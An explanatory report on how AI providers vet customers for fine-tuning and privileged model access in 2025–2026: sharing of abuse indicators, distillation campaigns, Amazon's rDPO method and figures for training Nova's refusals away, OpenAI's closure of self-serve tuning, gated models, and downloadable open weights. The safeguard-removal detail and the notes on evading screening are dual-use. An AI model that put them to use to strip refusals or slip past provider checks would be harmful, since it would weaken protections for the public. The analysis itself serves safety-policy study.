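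The privacy objection is serious because an investigation can reveal a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. When Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests, Anthropic received the internal code and working passwords of several Chinese companies from an engineer who thought he was using Kimi. Anthropic points out that Moonshot was responsible for sending that material, but any provider that investigates a reseller's traffic will see private information belonging to the reseller's customers.

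Sharing can also spread a mistake. If one provider wrongly connects Fernside to a criminal network and passes on its details, Fernside could lose access at three companies at once. If Fernside appeals to the first company, the others might not hear about it. Providers could reduce this risk by treating shared indicators as a reason to investigate rather than ban, setting expiry dates for them, and telling each other when a customer wins an appeal.

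Competition law makes companies cautious as well. Rivals that agree on whom to exclude may harm competition, even if they have good reasons. AI companies were unsure how much they could share under antitrust guidance, according to The Slop News. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the government for clearer antitrust rules.

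This objection is stronger for distillation than for harmful fine-tuning. A distiller may be building a cheaper rival product, so the companies that exclude it protect their own sales as well as the public. Google said that distillation does not usually put ordinary users at risk and mainly threatens developers. Someone who trains a model to give weapons instructions isn't competing with OpenAI for customers. An agreement limited to that kind of abuse would be easier to defend, provided companies did not also use it to share the names of customers they suspected of building competing models.

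### Government action in 2026

American officials and politicians treated replacement accounts mainly as a problem of Chinese competition. On 22 April, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and it would authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The White House published a memo on the subject the next day. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that the administration promised to warn companies about foreign campaigns, let them coordinate their defences, work with them on best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign groups accountable.

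FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, had welcomed the companies' own agreement earlier that month but wanted more explicit government oversight so that the companies could share more. The agencies' September advisory asked AI companies, cloud providers and resellers of model access to compare activity with one another.

The agencies also recommended subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. Doing the same with fine-tuning would be risky. A provider that secretly returned worse models to customers it suspected would sometimes give one to an honest customer, who would have paid for it and might build a product on it. If the provider openly rejected the job instead, that customer could at least complain.

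Chinese critics saw these actions as trade policy. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls. The objection has some force, because American companies asked for penalties against their own competitors and Anthropic openly connects the issue to its support for restricting chip exports. These interests don't make the evidence about fraudulent accounts false, but they are a reason for someone other than the companies to check it.

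Uren doubted that government action would achieve much, because the grey market is profitable and its many customers would still want access. He thought penalties against particular companies were more promising, since Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States. But in June the US government held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

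Sanctions are even less suited to harmful fine-tuning, because they work by threatening a large company's investment and foreign sales, and a person with ten training examples and a borrowed identity may have neither. Governments could do more against such a person by telling companies which indicators they may lawfully share and what they owe customers they mistakenly link to a network.

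## Approval programmes and the end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, 2025 to 2026

Some legitimate customers need a model that refuses less. A film company may want summaries of scripts full of swearing, and a security team may want a fake phishing email to train its staff. If such a customer fine-tunes a model to refuse less, it can look just like an abuser. In October 2025 Amazon began supplying approved businesses with versions of its Nova models that had looser safeguards.

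AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced the scheme for Nova Lite and Nova Pro in one American region. Customers can ask for looser settings on safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Some controls stay fixed, including those that protect children and privacy.

A customer applies through its AWS account manager or a support ticket. AWS requires an "approved business use case", but its announcement doesn't explain what qualifies. Fernside, the invented veterinary email company, might have a good case, because vets routinely use ketamine and Nova's default rules guard against the misuse of controlled substances. But the safety domain also covers weapons, which Fernside has no reason to discuss. If AWS loosened the whole domain, Fernside would get a more permissive model than it needs.

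### How Amazon trains the refusals away

In its general guide, AWS advises customers to reword prompts that Nova refuses. AWS's *Teaching models to forget* explains that this often fails because Nova learned its refusals in training, so removing them takes more training.

The original training used pairs of answers to the same prompt, and it made the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. For a request to write a phishing email, the preferred answer was a refusal. Amazon now swaps the pair, so that the email becomes the target and the refusal becomes the answer to forget. It calls the method reverse direct preference optimisation, or rDPO. For each pair, training tries to reduce this number, the loss:

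loss = −log σ(β × [log(target now ÷ target before) − log(refusal now ÷ refusal before)])

"Target now" is the probability that the model in training assigns to the target answer, and "target before" is the probability the original model assigned to it. The refusal terms are defined the same way. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model.

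Before training, nothing has changed, so both ratios are 1, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the email and halves the probability of the refusal. With β set to 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

Negative preference optimisation, an older method, uses only the refusal from each comparison, so it pushes the model away from refusing without showing it what to write instead. It made little progress in AWS's tests, while the model trained with rDPO ranked the target response above the refusal almost every time after about 30 training steps. AWS thinks Nova's safety training was too strong to overcome just by pushing the model away from refusals.

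The training produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves, and leaves Nova's weights unchanged. AWS shares the adapter with the customer's account, where it appears as a separate model, and relaxes the filters on that model's answers to match. Microsoft did not link its controls in this way. It approved looser filters for Ayala's organisation but still rejected the organisation's training data.

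AWS tested an adapted version of Nova 2 Lite, a newer model than the two in the 2025 announcement.

| Domain | What it covers | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Dangerous activities, weapons, controlled substances | 86.5% | 32.8% |
| Sensitive content | Profanity, nudity, bullying | 79.0% | 33.6% |
| Fairness | Bias and culture | 51.8% | 23.8% |
| Security | Malware and malicious content | 91.6% | 45.7% |

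The adapted model lost little ability. Its score fell from 86.4% to 85.2% on a maths test and from 74.8% to 73% on a coding test.

AWS describes the drop in refusals as fewer legitimate requests blocked, but its figures don't separate legitimate requests from harmful ones. On "red team" prompts, which are usually attempts to make a model misbehave, refusals fell from 98.1% to 47%. AWS also says an adapted model behaves exactly like ordinary Nova in domains where the customer has not loosened the controls. Its figures can't confirm this, because it gives no results for a model with controls loosened in only one domain, or for the fixed controls on children and privacy.

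Amazon requires approval for its ready-made adapter but not for the technique itself. AWS directs customers who want to run their own unlearning experiments to its preference-training tools, which work on Nova and more than 20 open models. If a customer trained Nova this way without approval, the standard filters would presumably still apply to the model's answers, but a customer who trained an open model could run it without those filters.

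### Nova Forge

Amazon's Nova Forge service, announced in December 2025, lets a company start training from an earlier stage of Nova's development instead of adding a layer to the finished model. According to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, an administrator of the customer's account requests access from the AWS console, and the Nova team confirms approval by email.

Forge costs $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). The experiment that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples cost at most $0.20. Forge's price probably deters more casual abusers than the review does. The price matters more because Amazon's later monitoring of Forge models is fully automated and stores no prompts or answers.

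In its Forge instructions, AWS mentions the looser content settings for the first-generation Lite and Pro models. A customer has to talk separately to its account manager to get them, but one company could apparently have both a heavily customised Nova and weaker refusals.

### OpenAI's closing dates

While Amazon was adding ways to train its models, OpenAI was closing its fine-tuning service to the public. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in April 2026 that some fine-tuned models would stop working in October, and in May it set the dates for ending new fine-tuning jobs. It later added the January shutdowns.

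| Date | Scheduled change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Only organisations that have used a tuned model in the past 60 days can order jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini stop working |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can order new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stop working |

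The last two dates are only eight days apart. If Fernside trains a new version of its model on 6 January, it will have just over a week to use that version. For most customers, new fine-tuning jobs therefore stopped being worthwhile well before the official deadline.

OpenAI announced the January shutdown of these models on 14 October, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. It doesn't explain the shorter notice. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team after a model's shutdown date, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this includes tuned models.

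As a side effect, the July rule stopped anyone who stole the key to a dormant account from using it to start a harmful fine-tuning job, even if the account's owner had fine-tuned models years earlier.

### Why OpenAI closed the service

OpenAI explained the shutdown in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. The quoted passages do not mention abuse.

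Other explanations are guesses. The customer who started the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant quoted by Sawers, said fine-tuning was too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users compared with better prompts and tools.

The timetable doesn't fit an urgent safety problem, because OpenAI let active customers keep ordering jobs for eight months, and customers could still fine-tune its models through Microsoft. Safety may still have been a motive, since researchers had repeatedly shown that customers could use the service to remove a model's refusals. Closing to new customers first would reduce abuse, but it is also the normal way to wind down a product.

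OpenAI's stated reason is plausible for a company like Fernside, which mainly wants emails sorted and answered in the right tone. A current model with a few examples in the prompt could probably do that. Some larger companies had a different experience. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a software company whose internal programming system does not appear in public training data. Models that could look up information about the system passed 11% of C3 AI's coding tests. With agents and tools, the strongest models reached about 60%, but each answer took roughly two minutes.

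### What large customers can still negotiate

OpenAI's schedule closes "self-serve" job creation, so the company could still tune models under negotiated contracts, a service it had offered since 2023 through its Custom Models programme. OpenAI also added the closure notice to its 2024 announcement about that programme, but the notice concerns the fine-tuning platform. It is unclear from the notice whether a large company can still pay OpenAI to train a model.

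In February 2026, Microsoft extended support for fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers. Hundreds of them were using fine-tuned versions, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's official blog.

In May, the month OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a preview to a full commercial service with guaranteed support. It described the service as "gated", meaning customers must request access and be approved. Microsoft did not publish its approval criteria in that announcement. Approved applicants could tune a stronger OpenAI model through Microsoft than OpenAI's own self-serve customers could.

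### Use without tuning

For the strongest models, approval usually lets a customer use a model with fewer restrictions, not train it. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Microsoft lists an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, as a "gated research preview". Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose legitimate work its safeguards would otherwise block.

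OpenAI has also offered a specialised cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, as a preview. It will retire the model on 1 February 2027 and advises customers to move to the "most capable cyber model available to you", which suggests that different customers have access to different cyber models. OpenAI may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, so a security firm that builds its product on one risks losing the model at short notice even if the firm follows all of OpenAI's rules.

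Approved Mythos customers come under Anthropic's retention rule for Covered Models, but so do Fable customers, who need no special application.

| Programme | What an approved customer gets | Can the customer tune it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's content settings | Nova with fewer refusals | Amazon supplies the adapter |
| Nova Forge | Training on Nova from an early stage | Yes |
| Microsoft's GPT-5 service | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Yes |
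| Anthropic's Mythos | The model behind Fable, with fewer safeguards | No tuning announced |
| OpenAI's cyber models | A specialised security model | Not through the self-serve platform |

OpenAI stopped adding models to its fine-tuning platform when it began closing the platform. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have offered customers fine-tuning on its strongest security models.

Under this arrangement, the provider can test one permissive model thoroughly before offering it, and it knows which safeguards it has relaxed. When customers tune models themselves, each job produces a different model, and the provider has to discover what changed. Such a programme would also make it less likely that a security firm would accidentally weaken a model's refusals while teaching it about malware, as in the earlier example, because the firm could apply for a suitable model instead.

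The disadvantage is that every approved customer may receive more freedom than its work requires. For example, a team that checks its own company's network doesn't need every ability a malware laboratory needs. Amazon's four domains are more precise but still broad.

### The nationality restriction of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it later lifted the restriction. Providers have a much harder time applying a rule based on nationality than the usual rule based on country.

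A provider can block a country by checking each customer's address, payment card and internet connection, but none of these shows citizenship. If the provider blocked France, a French engineer working for a company in Chicago would pass all three checks, and an American working in Paris might fail them.

A company's registration papers don't help either, because they identify the business and perhaps its owners, but not the employees who use the model. To enforce a nationality rule, a provider would have to check each of those employees' passports or make the company promise to do so. It would also have to control shared API keys, since software can send a request on behalf of anyone. A small company like Fernside might have to sort six colleagues by citizenship before it could use the model to answer emails.

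The rule would also have done little to prevent harmful fine-tuning. Anthropic did not offer self-service fine-tuning on either model, and a US citizen can train a model on harmful data as easily as anyone else.

### Tuning moves to open models

Companies that still want their own models can turn to open ones. According to Lorica, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, began by lightly fine-tuning commercial models. These improved at the chosen tasks but got worse at others. The company now starts from a strong open model and trains it in several stages. Lorica says Cursor, Cisco and Reddit are exploring similar approaches.

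Several hosts compete for this business. Together AI offers to turn open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into "custom models you own" through *Together Post-Training*. When Sawers wrote in May, cloud platforms also still offered managed tuning of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker moved from applications to open sign-up, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. It started in October 2025 as a private beta that people had to request access to, InfoQ reported in *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*. In *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the company invites anyone to sign up. Tinker began with 14 open models and has since added more than 20, ranging from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

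Tinker also changes what a provider can inspect. OpenAI can screen a complete training file before a job starts. Tinker's customers instead write their own training program, which calls four functions on Tinker's machines to generate text, calculate how the weights should change, apply the change and save the result. The program can send examples a few at a time and decide what to send next based on the model's latest answers.

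Thinking Machines can still monitor what passes through those functions, and its terms allow this. But the full dataset may not exist when a job starts, and a harmless first batch is little evidence that later ones will be harmless. The company would have to keep screening throughout the job and be able to stop it partway.

### Weights that a suspension cannot recall

Tinker's customers can also download some tuned models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Downloading Weights* explains how to save the adapter that training produced, which customers can keep after the download link expires. According to the lab's *Manage Checkpoints*, they can then combine the adapter with a copy of the open model it was trained on, and run the result on other machines or publish it.

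Under terms revised on 10 January 2026, Thinking Machines Lab allows downloads only of certain open models and customers' modified versions of them. It excludes its own models unless it agrees otherwise in writing. Read literally, the permission also covers only open models that existed when the terms were revised.

When a contract ends normally, the company tries to keep stored weights available for export for 30 days. It makes no such promise when it ends the contract because the customer broke the rules. That exception denies an abuser a last chance to export a model, but it doesn't affect weights the abuser downloaded earlier.

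The last reliable moment to act is therefore before the first download. The simplest form of the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested cost about $1 per job, so checking a model at that point need not be expensive. The provider would have to check every saved version, because a customer can download one saved partway through training. Honest customers would wait a few minutes, or longer if someone had to investigate a false alarm.

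Even a perfect check at Tinker would leave the original open models available elsewhere. Thinking Machines published the weights of its own model, Inkling, in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes a trillion-parameter model and a smaller version with 276 billion. An independent copy, published as *Inkling*, carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and its operator adds no rules on acceptable use. It is debatable whether Thinking Machines' use policy binds someone who downloads that copy, and the company may have no account to suspend if they break it.

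Size still limits what people can do with these files. At two bytes per parameter, the full Inkling model takes up about two terabytes and needs a rack of expensive chips to run. A model with 4 billion parameters, the smallest on Tinker, takes up about eight gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Someone who wants to run the largest open models will often have to rent computing power, which requires another account that a provider could close.

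### Does strict vetting only move abuse elsewhere?

Critics of strict vetting can argue that it drives abusers to other models instead of stopping them. Someone OpenAI rejects can download an open model, remove its refusals and use it unmonitored. OpenAI then has no logs of that use, no chance to warn the police and no way to switch the model off. On this view, a company might do more good by accepting a doubtful customer and monitoring them closely.

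Defenders of vetting reply that displaced abusers end up with a weaker model. Thinking Machines described Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The newsletter Interconnects AI did not expect an open model to match Mythos in 2026, because the Chinese laboratories that make many of the best open models are short of resources. The research group Epoch AI measured the gap in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

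That reply is fairly strong for Mythos. If a new model can find security flaws that older ones miss, a six-month lead gives software companies time to fix some of them before an equally capable model is free to download. The benefit is temporary, so a provider has to treat its approval programme as a way to give defenders time, and make sure they use it.

The reply is much weaker for the models that customers could fine-tune. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If open models were six or seven months behind the best closed ones in October 2026, they roughly matched the closed models of spring 2026, which were about a year newer than GPT-4.1. Epoch AI's comparison covers only cybersecurity, but it suggests that an abuser whom OpenAI turned away could have switched to a better open model.

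Moving to Tinker or a self-run model still takes effort. OpenAI's customers could start a job by uploading a file and choosing a few settings. Tinker's customers need to write code, and people who run a model themselves also need suitable hardware. Some people would give up, especially those acting on impulse, but a criminal group with a programmer probably would not.

A simple comparison shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *d* be the share of refused abusers who carry on with another model, and *r* the harm they do with it, as a fraction of the harm they could have done with the original. Let *m* be the share of that original harm that the provider would have prevented by accepting them and monitoring their use. Refusing them reduces harm if

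d × r < 1 − m

If 70% of refused applicants carry on and do 80% as much harm, 56% of the original harm remains. Refusal is then better than accepting and monitoring them if monitoring would have prevented only 30% of the harm, leaving 70%, but worse if it would have prevented 60%, leaving 40%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a policy can suit one service and not another. With old tunable models, *r* may be 1 or higher, so refusing abusers helps only if many of them give up or the provider's monitoring is poor. FAR AI's tests in early 2025 suggest that monitoring was poor. For someone who wants a single set of dangerous instructions, *m* is also low unless the provider can block the answer itself.

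The comparison leaves out customers whom a provider refuses by mistake. Some of them will also move to open models. A security firm that does so loses only convenience if the open model is good enough. If it isn't, the firm must defend its clients with a weaker model, while the abusers it faces may be using stolen access to a stronger one.
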